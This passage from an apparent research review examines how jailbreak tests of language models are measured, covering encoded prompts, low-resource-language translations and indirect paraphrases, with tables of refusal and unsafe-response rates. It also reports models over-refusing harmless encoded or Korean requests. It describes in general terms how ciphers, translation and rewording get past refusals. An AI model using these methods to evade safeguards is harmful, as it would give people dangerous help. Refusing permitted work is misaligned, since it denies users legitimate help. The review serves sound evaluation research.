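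To find out whether a model refuses every encoded request, testers have to send harmless requests in the same encoding, because a decoding test doesn't show this. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did so in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, replacing letters with look-alike characters in 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar themes. All four models they tested could read the encoded text, with decoding scores between 88% and 98%.

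| Refusal rate | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, encoded | Harmless, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

Llama refused harmless encoded requests as often as harmful ones, so its refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful, while Qwen's still did. A test with only harmful prompts would not show this difference and would rank Llama first. With a different encoding, Mistral refused every request, harmful or harmless, but its decoding score was zero, so those refusals don't show how it treats requests it can read.

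Zhang and colleagues also put unencoded requests inside the wrapper that announces an encoding. On two of the four models, the wrapper rather than the changed characters accounted for the loss of distinction between harmful and harmless requests. This control takes little work, and without it a tester might attribute an effect of the wrapper's instructions to the encoding.

If the harmless questions have known answers, they also show whether the model can use what it reads. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse ordinary maths and biology questions, got past the refusals with eight jailbreak methods, and checked the answers. They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of accuracy lost:

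$$\mathrm{JTax} = \frac{\mathrm{BaseUtil}-\mathrm{JailUtil}}{\mathrm{BaseUtil}}$$

BaseUtil is the original model's accuracy, and JailUtil is its accuracy under the jailbreak, not counting refusals. A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 45% has a tax of 50%. In tests on Llama 3.1 models and Claude 3.5 Haiku, some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, while others reduced it by up to 92%.

None of the eight methods is a cipher. The methods that reduce performance the most have another model rewrite the prompt, which could change the question as well as distract the model answering it. A reversible encoding can't change the question, so any drop in performance must come from the model misreading the prompt or reasoning less well about what it has read.

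### A study that measured reading and refusing together

Li and colleagues combined both measurements. They taught models a fixed letter-substitution cipher, either by further training or with examples in the prompt. They tested each model in plain English and in the cipher, on 100 questions from each of three standard benchmarks and on 100 harmful requests. A program decoded the replies. A reply counted as unsafe only if two judge models, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, both rated it at least 3 out of 5 for harm.

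The table gives the results for the models that received further training, with accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

| Model | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, encoded | Unsafe, plain | Unsafe, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, before training | 90.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89.0% | 90.0% | 13.3% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.3% | 72.3% | 3.7% | 67.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 78.7% | 65.0% | 18.7% | 69.7% |
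| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.0% | 68.3% | 3.7% | 67.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 75.0% | 68.7% | 80.3% | 78.0% |

Before training, GPT-4.1 mini had a perfect safety score on encoded requests and got every encoded science question wrong. Once it could use the code, it complied with about three quarters of the harmful requests. Accuracy sometimes fell more than it did on ARC. For example, Qwen's score on maths word problems fell from 75.0% to 4.7%.

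Science questions differ from harmful requests in other ways besides being harmless, so Li and colleagues also wrote harmless counterparts of the harmful requests. For instance, they changed an article on trafficking endangered species into one on protecting them. GPT-4.1 mini fulfilled 99.0% of these harmless requests in plain English and 98.3% in code. Llama 3 8B fulfilled 91.7% and 87.3%. These results are stronger evidence than benchmark accuracy that the models could read the harmful prompts, because the harmless requests match the harmful ones in subject, length and format.

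The models learned to comply with harmful requests as well as to read the code. A tenth of their training examples were harmful requests with compliant answers, both in code. When Li and colleagues removed these, Llama 3 8B's unsafe rate on encoded requests fell from 67.7% to 40.3%, still far above its 1.7% in plain English. Gemini 3 Flash learned the code from examples in the prompt. Its unsafe rate rose from 2.3% in plain English to 43.0% in code when some examples were harmful, but only from 1% to 11% when all were harmless, so most of the increase probably came from the harmful examples. Claude 4 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern, with an unsafe rate in code of 12% after mixed examples and 28% after harmless ones.

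For Llama 3 8B, adding refusals in plain English to the training data left the unsafe rate on encoded requests almost unchanged at 38.3%. Adding the same refusals in code reduced it to 8.3%. The model could read the code, but its refusal training had not carried over to it.

### Decoding on request and decoding in action

Asking for the decoded text changes the task, because a model that writes out a harmful request in plain English then has the plain text in its context when it answers. Li and colleagues measured the effect on models trained with harmless examples only. When the models had to write out the plain text first, Llama 3 8B's unsafe rate fell from 40.3% to 14.3% and Gemma 7B's fell from 49.3% to 20.7%. A tester should therefore ask for the decoded text in a separate conversation, because asking in the same one would make the model look safer than it is.

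Even in a separate conversation, the test measures what a model can decode, which may differ from what it decodes when asked to act. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) tests comprehension separately from the response, and argues that requests in another script get past refusals because models fail to act on meaning they can recover. Li and colleagues found something similar in Llama 3 8B. They trained a simple classifier to recognize harmful plain-English requests from the model's internal activations. Without retraining, it also distinguished harmful from harmless requests in code, though less well. When they replaced some of the activations for encoded requests with those for the same requests in plain English, the rate of unsafe responses fell from 68% to 8%. This suggests that the original activations contained some information about harm, but that it did not reliably lead to a refusal.

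Questions with known answers can also underestimate how well a model reads encoded text. When Li and colleagues inserted stray characters into the encoded text at a rate of 30%, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell to 1% or less on all three benchmarks, but 45% of its responses to harmful requests were still unsafe. Dividing that unsafe rate by an accuracy of 1% would give an impossible 4,500%. The model could no longer recover enough detail to solve a maths problem, but it often recovered the general idea of a request. A reader who checked the replies found that 37% of those to harmful requests and 28% of those to their harmless counterparts followed the instruction coherently. Harmless requests of the same form are therefore a better control than exam questions.

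### What frontier models can read

Failing to decode common encodings is now mainly a problem for smaller models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude models on biology and other science questions using 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking effort lost 7.7%. In a review of transcripts from three of the models, decoding success correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.793), and Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. These figures use the best of ten ways of asking each question, so an ordinary prompt might do worse.

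Zhu and colleagues cite Guo, Sleight and Roger (2025), who found that models could translate a cipher accurately but struggled to reason when they had to write their reasoning in it. A wrong answer to a hard encoded question therefore doesn't prove that the model couldn't read the question.

Unfamiliar codes are harder for models to read. *Rashid* (2026) gave GPT-5.1 enciphered text in languages such as Hindi and Turkish, along with examples and word meanings, and asked it to recover the original. Its attempts scored below 5 out of 100 for overlap with the original text, close to random. Newer models may do better, but a tester who invents a code still has to check that each model can read it. With a common encoding and a frontier model, a low attack success rate is less likely to come from failed decoding. The tester then needs harmless encoded requests to find out whether the model, or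 a filter in front of it, is refusing text just because it is encoded.

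## Translation and mistranslated prompts

A program can decode a cipher and compare the result with the seed prompt, but nobody can reverse a translation exactly. A translator has to choose words, and a wrong choice can change the request. If a model answers a harmful prompt in Bengali after refusing it in English, its refusals may be weaker in Bengali, or the Bengali prompt may ask for something else.

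### The 2023 results

In 2023, two groups found that GPT-4 refused harmful requests less often in *low-resource languages*, which have little online text for models to learn from. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench into 12 languages and GPT-4's replies back into English, and labelled each reply by hand. The table gives their results for English and the four low-resource languages.

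| Language | Engaged with the request | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |

No single language reached the study's headline success rate of 79%. Yong and colleagues counted an instruction as a success if GPT-4 engaged with it in any of the four languages, but they made only one attempt in English. If the results in the four languages were independent, the rates in the table would combine to 84%, so much of the 79% comes from having four attempts.

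Attacks in Hmong and Guarani succeeded least often, but GPT-4 refused only 4.6% of the Hmong prompts. Most of its replies in these languages were unclear, and it often just named the language or translated the request. In other cases it misread the request, for example by taking a computer "script" for the script of a play. Google Translate may have chosen the theatrical word, or GPT-4 may have misread a correct translation. Yong and colleagues didn't investigate which had happened, and encouraged later researchers to use human translations.

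*The Language Barrier* (2024) reports that GPT-4 gave harmful replies more often when malicious prompts were in low-resource languages, but that its replies were also less relevant. The attack success rate alone therefore doesn't show how much the refusals weakened.

For *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built MultiJail by having native speakers translate 315 harmful English prompts into nine languages. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 0.95% of the English prompts, an average of 3.6% in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, and 10.2% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The gap therefore doesn't depend on machine translation. Both 2023 studies tested Bengali on the same version of GPT-4 and found similar success rates, 13.3% with machine translation and 12.7% with human translation. The prompts differed, though, so the match is only suggestive.

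Newer models also answer few plain translations, but the improvement is smaller than one comparison suggests. Marx and Dunaiski tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on MultiJail prompts in four African languages. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10%, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili. They compare this with a Swahili rate of 83.49% that they attribute to GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. That can't be the rate for plain translations, because Deng and colleagues reported an average of 14.92% for the three low-resource languages, including 28.25% for Bengali, which leaves at most 16.5% for Swahili. The larger number almost certainly comes from another experiment in the same study, which added an English jailbreak text to every translated prompt.

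### An equation with separate terms for prompt and language

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the possible causes statistically. They sent the MultiJail prompts in all ten languages to 61 model configurations, ten times each, and collected about 1.9 million responses, which GPT-5.2 judged. The configurations covered 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, and most of the models ran at four randomness settings.

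Their method, item response theory, comes from the analysis of exams. A student's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. Here the models are the students, and a safe response counts as a correct answer. The probability that model j responds safely to prompt i in language L is

$$P(\mathrm{safe}_{ijL}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j+\delta_{jL})-(\beta_i+\gamma_L+\tau_{iL})]\big)$$

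The function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The first bracket is the model's ability, and the second is the prompt's difficulty.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ_j | How safely model j responds overall |
| δ_jL | How much safer or less safe model j is in language L |
| β_i | How hard it is to respond safely to prompt i in English |
| γ_L | The difficulty that language L adds to every prompt |
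| τ_iL | Any further difficulty that prompt i has in language L |
| α_i | How sharply prompt i separates safer models from less safe ones |

The last three terms that depend on language (δ, γ and τ) are zero for English, which serves as the reference.

Suppose a model has an ability of 1 in Thai, a prompt has an English difficulty of 0, Thai adds 0.2, and α is 2. If τ is 0, the model responds safely with probability σ(1.6), or 83%. If τ is 1.5, the probability falls to σ(−1.4), or 20%. A high τ therefore flags a prompt that draws more unsafe responses in one language than expected from its difficulty in English, the difficulty added by the language, and the models' abilities. Exam boards look for the same pattern in translated exams, when students who do well on the other questions get one wrong.

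The equation alone can't separate γ from τ, because adding 1 to every Thai τ and subtracting 1 from the Thai γ would leave all the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the 40 prompts that behaved most consistently across languages as anchors and held their τ close to zero. For the other prompts, they assumed that most values of τ are small and a few are large.

This makes the method better at finding isolated errors than widespread ones. If a translator softened every prompt in one language, most of the effect would go into γ, and no single prompt would stand out. Zhang and colleagues tested their way of choosing anchors on simulated data. When half the prompts had shifted in the same direction, 60% of the chosen anchors were shifted prompts, worse than the 50% expected from choosing at random. With shifts like those they estimated in the real data, it did better than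 chance.

The fitted values capture something about individual prompts. Zhang and colleagues held out a fifth of the data and used the equation to predict it. The equation ranked a random safe response above a random unsafe one 94% of the time with τ included and 89% without it.

English had the highest unsafe rate of the ten languages for 22 of the 61 model configurations, including every Grok and DeepSeek configuration and two of the five Claude ones. Grok models gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Counting each model once, at its standard settings, is fairer because configurations of the same model behave alike. By that count, English had the highest unsafe rate for 6 of the 16 models.

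Grok might have given some safe responses because it failed to understand the prompt. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to look for signs of this and found them in 2.2% of Grok's responses in the three low-resource languages. Excluding these responses changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point. The check can't detect a mistranslated prompt if the model understood the translated text.

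### What native speakers found in MultiJail

Deng and colleagues asked a second group of native speakers to check a random sample of the translations, aiming for a pass rate above 97%. Zhang and colleagues later had native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rate all 945 translations into those languages, from 1 (unintelligible) to 5 (excellent). They rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found notable issues in another 66. The pass rate is 96% counting only the 40 as failures, and 89% counting all 106. Only one person rated each language, so agreement between speakers is unknown.

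Six of the poor translations were also among the 50 with the most extreme values of τ, where chance alone would put about two. Four were in Bengali and two in Chinese:

- The Bengali translator turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car".
- The Chinese version of the same prompt mentioned connecting wires to start the car, but made the illegal purpose less explicit.
- In both languages, a slang verb for secretly drugging someone's drink became a verb for drinking it.
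- A Bengali prompt about selling illegal drugs became one about selling medicine.
- A Bengali prompt about attacking a country with nuclear weapons became one about letting a country build them.

All six errors changed or softened the request, yet all six had a positive τ, meaning more unsafe labels than expected. The judge labelled 57% of responses to the Bengali car prompt unsafe. Some models may have worked out the intended meaning from its mention of a car alarm and failed to refuse a harmful request. The judge may also have mislabelled harmless advice about warming an engine as help with theft.

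Looking for high values of τ is a weak way to find bad translations. It found only 6 of the 40 bad translations, and the other 44 prompts it flagged had no comparable translation error. It would also miss an error that made a prompt so harmless that every answer was safe, because such an error would lower τ.

A single idiom can also distort conclusions about a whole hazard category. Among the 100 highest values of τ, theft had the highest average, at 4.02 over 18 cases. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models transfer physical concepts such as theft and weapons between languages less reliably than abstract ones. But at least eight of those 18 cases are the hot-wiring prompt in different languages. Without those eight, the average for theft falls to 2.1, lower than for most other categories.

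Some of the English seeds were also unsuitable. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate how harmful each of the 315 seeds looked, and it rated 45 (14%) as benign or mostly harmless. One was a request for ways to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card, which a model should answer in every language. No people checked the 45 ratings, although the native speakers had also noticed the credit card prompt.

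An accurate translation can also seem less threatening than the original. The native speakers examined 30 prompts that had perfect translation ratings but extreme values of τ, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. In five of those, the translation seemed less threatening, less specific, or more formal or casual than the English. For example, a request for the home address of a named American executive would not easily strike a Thai reader as dangerous, so its apparent purpose may be lost even though the request is translated correctly. The speakers examined only prompts with extreme values, so it isn't clear whether mismatches are less common among prompts with less extreme values.

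Translation quality, measured by automatic scores such as LaBSE and COMET, explained about 1% of the variation in τ. The correlation between these scores and τ within each language averaged about −0.10, which gives 0.01 when squared. The native speakers' ratings had an even weaker correlation, −0.01. But the average τ was 0.58 for the poor or unintelligible translations and 0.13 for the good or excellent ones. Errors can greatly affect τ where they occur and still explain little of the total variation, because only 4% of the translations are that bad.

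The automatic scores may also understate the relationship, because their average correlation with the native speakers' ratings was only 0.29 in Bengali and 0.09 in Chinese. Even so, poor translation is unlikely to explain most of the differences between prompts. Language and hazard category together explained another 8%, and the causes of the rest are unknown.

### Whether better translation raises the success rate

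Marx and Dunaiski reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They reported correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 between translation quality and the share of conversations that produced harmful answers, and called translation quality the critical factor for low-resource languages. In their data, harmful answers were more common with better translations, while Zhang and colleagues found that better translations received slightly safer answers.

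The two results may describe different things. Marx and Dunaiski don't say whether each data point in their correlation is a conversation or a language, but their published averages suggest that it is a language. The table shows these averages with the average BLEU score of the back-translated text. For the last column, native speakers corrected the opening prompt and then continued the conversation themselves.

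| Language | BLEU | Harmful, machine translation | Harmful, native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| Afrikaans | 0.67 | 69.4% | 89.4% |
| Kiswahili | 0.52 | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| isiZulu | 0.50 | 49.1% | 61.7% |
| isiXhosa | 0.48 | 45.7% | 58.0% |

Across the four African languages, the correlation between average quality and the machine-translation rate is between 0.87 and 0.94, depending on which quality score is used, which is close to the published range. If correlations were this high across individual conversations, which either produce a harmful answer or don't, translation quality would almost determine the outcome.

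If the data points are four languages, the evidence is weak, because a correlation across four points has to reach 0.95 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Google Translate does worst on isiZulu and isiXhosa, which have the least text online, and the tested models probably understand them worst for the same reason. Both languages drew more irrelevant and nonsensical replies, which could result from either poor translation or the models' poor grasp of the language.

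Before the test, Marx and Dunaiski had also filtered out all conversations except those that scored well above their language's average. This left the differences between languages but removed most of the variation in quality within each one, so the study provides little evidence about how a bad translation compares with a good one in the same language.

In the sessions with native speakers, harmful answers rose by 12.7 percentage points in isiZulu, 12.3 in isiXhosa and 15.3 in English. Marx and Dunaiski take the isiZulu and isiXhosa increases as confirmation that poor translation had held the earlier rates down, but translation can't explain the English increase, since the English prompts didn't need translating. The speakers adapted their messages to each reply, which could explain the increase in all three languages.

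The two studies conflict less than their correlations suggest, because Zhang and colleagues compared prompts within a language, while Marx and Dunaiski probably compared languages. If bad translation weakened every isiXhosa prompt, it would lower the overall success rate for isiXhosa but mostly change γ, not τ, in Zhang and colleagues' equation, so both findings could be correct.

Whether a test uses single prompts or conversations may matter too, because each added message is another chance to lose meaning. If each message independently has a 95% chance of keeping its meaning, all five messages in a conversation keep it 77% of the time. At 80% per message, that falls to 33%. For single prompts, Marx and Dunaiski found that language affected how many replies were irrelevant but had no significant effect on how many were harmful. They had only 47 single prompts, too few to rule out a modest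 effect.

### Prompts chosen by their English answers

Studies of newer models disagree about whether translation still weakens refusals. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which relied on human labels, found that safeguards were slightly weaker outside English and that jailbreak protection was the weakest. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), translated prompts succeeded 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as the English seed prompts against Olmo, Gemma and two Apertus models, but Llama failed most often in English.

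Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, found that models gave less harmful answers to Korean prompts than to English ones. They extended FORTRESS to 1,235 tasks, which native Korean speakers translated without AI tools and checked by translating back. Judge models scored answers from 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, from 0 to 100 on the number and severity of their harmful details. On the 565 tasks with no reference to a particular country, the average score was about 10 points lower in Korean. Scores were lower in Korean for 12 of the 14 models, including Mistral Large 3, whose score fell by 28 points.

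Part of the drop came from general caution, since models also refused harmless requests more often in Korean, in some cases about twice as often. But even when they didn't refuse, 12 models gave significantly less harmful detail in Korean.

Lee and colleagues then removed the role-play and other jailbreak tactics, leaving plain requests of one or two sentences. The gap in compliance between English and Korean shrank to 0.9 percentage points on average, but its direction varied by model. Five closed models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, complied 4.5 points less often in Korean, while five open models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4, complied 6.0 points more often. Results for models made for Korean users were mixed.

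How the testers chose the prompts probably explains part of the 10-point drop. Red-teamers had repeatedly refined the jailbreaks in English against models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, and kept the ones that worked. Lee and colleagues suggest that translation disrupts the wording and pacing that made the English versions effective. If so, the translated prompts make the same request less persuasively.

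*The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), by Welo Data, a company that supplies training data for AI, describes a test of whether models would give unsafe answers to translated versions of prompts they had refused in English. Welo Data's *Global Security Blind Spots*, which covers 79 languages, reports that translation alone was enough to produce unsafe answers in many cases.

The natural measure for such a test is the *bypass rate*:

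$$B_L = P(\text{unsafe in language } L \mid \text{safe in English})$$

The bypass rate counts only the prompts that a model answers safely in English but unsafely in translation. Suppose a model answers any prompt unsafely 10% of the time, at random, in every language. Out of 1,000 prompts, it answers about 900 safely in English and then answers about 90 of those unsafely in translation. The bypass rate is 10%, although translation has no effect. About 90 other prompts change from unsafe to safe and are not counted.

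Translating only the prompts that succeeded in English creates the opposite error. The same random model answers about 100 of the 1,000 prompts unsafely in English. About 10 of those succeed again after translation, so translation seems to prevent 90% of the harm. The bias is smaller with real jailbreaks, because one that works repeatedly doesn't succeed only by chance, but it is in the same direction.

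A simple control for both errors is to send the English prompts a second time. In the example, 10% of the safe answers would turn unsafe on the repeat, the same share as in translation, so the tester would see that translation had not increased the rate. The control is less exact if answers are more random in some languages than in others. Zhang and colleagues found that models were more likely to give a mix of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt in low-resource languages, so more of the changes in those languages could be due to chance.

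If a prompt counts as bypassed when any of 79 translations gets an unsafe label, each additional language adds another chance of a judging error, as each repeated attempt does.

Even after these corrections, a safe answer in English doesn't show that the translation still contains the request, so testers need to check the translation itself.

### Designs that isolate the cause

As with encoded prompts, testers can pair translated prompts with harmless twins to see whether a model is reacting to the harm or only to the language or topic. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) built 385 such pairs. GPT-5.4 replaced the harmful phrases, and human reviewers checked that structure and length stayed the same. The researchers tested the pairs in 18 languages on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B.

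Twins can also help find bad translations. If a native speaker reads both translated prompts and can't tell which is harmful, the translation has lost the difference. Ifebi and colleagues used Google Translate, and in Guarani the models' internal activations for harmful and harmless prompts overlapped at every layer. They interpret this as the models failing to represent the harm. But translations that blurred the difference between the twins would produce a similar overlap, and human readers could tell which explanation was right.

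Their success rates need the same caution. Llama's average success rate rose from about 8% in the languages with the most training data to over 70% in those with less, and reached 100% in Yoruba. The judge counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success. A filter removed replies that were too short, garbled or in the wrong language, but it kept fluent, irrelevant replies, such as those that only translated the request.

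In one part of the study, Ifebi and colleagues added meaning drift on purpose by translating each prompt into the target language, back into English, and into the target language again. The attack success rate rose from 14% to 51% for Aya in Korean and from 15% to 48% for Llama in Hindi. They attribute the increase to phrasing that makes harm harder to detect. The extra translations could also have made the requests less harmful, and the judge would still have counted answers to them as successes.

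Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, translated only one part of a prompt at a time. In the harmless prompt *Write a recipe that will help me bake a layer cake*, "Write a recipe" is the instruction and "bake a layer cake" is the subject. A tester can translate either part into Spanish and leave the rest in English. If models refuse a harmful prompt less often when its subject is in Spanish than when its instruction is, then refusal depends on which part is translated, not only on whether the prompt contains Spanish.

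| Model | Spanish: fewer refusals with the subject translated | Chinese: fewer refusals with the subject translated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.3 points | 5.3 points |
| DeepSeek | 5.3 points | −0.5 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.5 points | 1.6 points |
| Mistral Small 4 | 13.7 points | 2.6 points |

Only Mistral's 13.7-point difference in Spanish remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The design is also flawed because the subject is usually longer than the instruction, so translating the subject puts more foreign text in the prompt. In Chinese, the translated subjects averaged 14.3 characters and the instructions 5.3.

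Before the main analysis, Zhou and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5 check whether each mixed prompt kept the intent of its seed. The model rejected 24 of 28 copyright prompts even in English, where they were identical to their seeds, so lost meaning cannot explain these rejections. Each prompt had to pass in all nine combinations of English, Spanish and Chinese, so no copyright prompts reached the analysis. Testers can easily measure this kind of error by including unaltered seeds among the prompts they check.

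In a separate task, they also asked Gemini to recover both parts of each prompt, and it did so for 70% of them. When they compared only behaviours for which it had recovered both versions, Gemini's differences were 4.6 points for Spanish and 6.0 for Chinese. Failure to read the prompts is therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect on Gemini, although the Spanish result was not statistically significant in this smaller sample.

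Cultural adaptation changes the setting of a request to suit the new audience. To measure the effects of language and setting separately, Lee and colleagues wrote four versions of 670 tasks that mention particular places or institutions: in English and in Korean, each with an American and a Korean setting. Changing the setting lowered the harm score by about 4 points on average, compared with 10 for changing the language. For two Korean models, K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, the language effect was about 7 points smaller in a Korean setting, so a test that only translates American prompts would overstate how much safer those models are in Korean.

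Cultural adaptation had the opposite effect in CAGE, a benchmark cited by Lee and colleagues, where prompts adapted to Korea succeeded more often than direct translations. CAGE used a language model to generate its prompts and covered broader kinds of harm, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

An adapted prompt deliberately changes the original request. If a question about a museum in New York becomes one about a museum in Seoul, a full answer to one doesn't answer the other. Reviewers have to judge whether the two requests are equally harmful and equally easy to answer, which is harder than judging whether they are the same. Models may also have less information about a Korean museum than an American one, and so give fewer harmful details without being more likely to refuse. Asking harmless factual questions about both museums would show how much of the difference comes from missing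 information.

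## Paraphrase and indirect phrasing

Paraphrases should be the easiest rewrites to check, because anyone who reads English can compare an English request with its English paraphrase, while checking a translation takes someone who knows both languages. A paraphrase can still fail to make the original request, most often when its wording is less direct.

### One request in five forms

For *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou and colleagues took 370 seed prompts from HarmBench and AdvBench, covering physical harm, cyber-abuse, fraud and violent crime. They tested each seed in five forms:

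- the original English wording
- an English paraphrase, made by translating the seed into a distant language and back
- a Chinese translation
- a mixed-language version, in which an English sentence has its noun phrases in Chinese
- an indirect version, which turns the request into a hypothetical or roundabout question

The tested models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, which newer models have since replaced. Zhou and colleagues fixed all the rewrites in advance, so every model received identical text. In some earlier tests, the tested model did the rewriting, so the results mixed its skill at rewriting with its safety. Translation programs also process harmful text that safety-trained models often refuse. Only the indirect versions needed a language model, and they were written by DeepSeek-V3, one of the five tested models.

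The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, made by Anthropic, which produced none of the tested models. Given each response and its seed, it labeled whether the response gave usable harmful help. Kappa between its labels and a human annotator's was 0.92 for English responses and 0.82 for Chinese ones. The table gives the share of the 370 seeds that got an unsafe answer.

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Chinese | Mixed | Indirect | Any of the five |
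|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 7.3% | 13.5% | 7.3% | 8.4% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 6.2% | 4.3% | 6.2% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.2% | 15.1% | 15.1% | 10.8% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.3% | 7.8% | 6.5% | 7.3% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 13.8% | 20.0% | 19.2% | 6.8% | 25.1% |

No form was the most dangerous for every model. Six of the 20 comparisons between a rewritten form and the original were statistically significant, and five of those showed fewer unsafe responses. The exception was GPT-4o-mini in Chinese, where 24 seeds went from safe to unsafe and 2 went the other way. The tests could detect only large differences, so they may have missed smaller ones.

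The combined rates are higher because different seeds failed in different forms. From 5.4% of seeds for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 13.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro got a safe answer in the original wording but an unsafe one in at least one other form. On average, testing a single form revealed only 53% of the seeds that failed in any of the five.

A combined rate also rises when a tester makes more attempts, so Zhou and colleagues checked how often repetition alone produced unsafe answers. They sent the original wording five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, at the setting that makes answers least random. The wording of DeepSeek-V3's answers changed in 98% of the repeats, but no seed prompt moved from safe to unsafe on either model. Chance therefore explains almost none of the new failures on those two models. They didn't run this test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest increase.

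The zero applies only at that setting. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, repetition alone got harmful answers to 42% of unaltered requests, by their informal reading. Repeating a prompt also can't reveal errors that come from the judge's instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that rewording those instructions while keeping their meaning changed the share of HarmBench responses labelled harmful.

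In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) rewrote harmful prompts in eleven emotional tones, such as fearful or polite, and reported increases in attack success rate of up to 57 percentage points across 16 models, including GPT-4o mini and Grok 4. On the HarmBench prompts, the average success rate across models was 10% with the original wording and 36% with rewrites tailored to each request, but no single tone averaged more than 13.8%. These figures are consistent only if a request counted as a success when any of the eleven tones worked, so most of the increase probably comes from comparing eleven attempts with one.

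### The harmless control

Zhou and colleagues put 250 harmless prompts through the same rewriting to test whether rewording weakens safety in particular or just makes models less consistent. The prompts came from XSTest, a collection of questions that sound dangerous but aren't, such as how to kill a Python process. Between 6% and 18% of them got an answer in the original wording but a refusal in some other form. Rewording thus turned refusals into answers and answers into refusals at similar rates.

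The two sets of prompts cover different topics, which weakens the comparison. Changes in meaning may also have raised the refusal rate on the harmless prompts. Many XSTest prompts use a word with both a violent and an innocent sense, and a translation program can pick the violent one, in which case the model would be refusing a different question from the original.

Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built a larger set of about 10,000 harmless prompts, grouped by paraphrase, to find requests that a model accepts in one wording and refuses in another. They checked that paraphrases kept the same intent by requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.60. That threshold blocked none of the unfaithful rewrites in Frias's tests, so some of these inconsistent pairs may not be requests for the same thing.

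### How a question softens a demand

Claude Sonnet 4.6 also rated whether each rewrite of a harmful seed kept its intent. It approved 91.9% of the paraphrases, 93.8% of the Chinese translations and 94.1% of the mixed-language prompts, but only 82.4% of the indirect versions. It therefore judged that about 65 of the 370 indirect prompts had lost the seed's intent. Zhou and colleagues explain that the rewriting sometimes softened a request into an abstract question.

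A demand such as *Give me the steps to bake a three-layer cake* specifies what the answer has to contain. *How might someone bake a three-layer cake?* could still get a full recipe, but a paragraph about patience and cooling times would also be a reasonable reply. *What makes three-layer cakes hard to bake?* can be answered fully without any steps, and that answer would be little use to someone trying to bake one.

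A request can survive being rephrased as a question. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) separates questions that seek information from questions that seek a task. *Could you give me the steps to bake a three-layer cake?* seeks a task, and nobody would answer it with just "yes". The request may be lost, however, when the rewrite turns a task into a topic.

People also phrase requests indirectly without meaning to attack a model. *How To Do Things With Prompts* examines two samples of nearly 1,000 prompts each, from 2023 and 2025. Information-seeking questions made up 32% of the 2023 sample and 31% of the 2025 sample, while commands made up 34% and 28%. Models therefore need to handle indirect requests safely in ordinary use.

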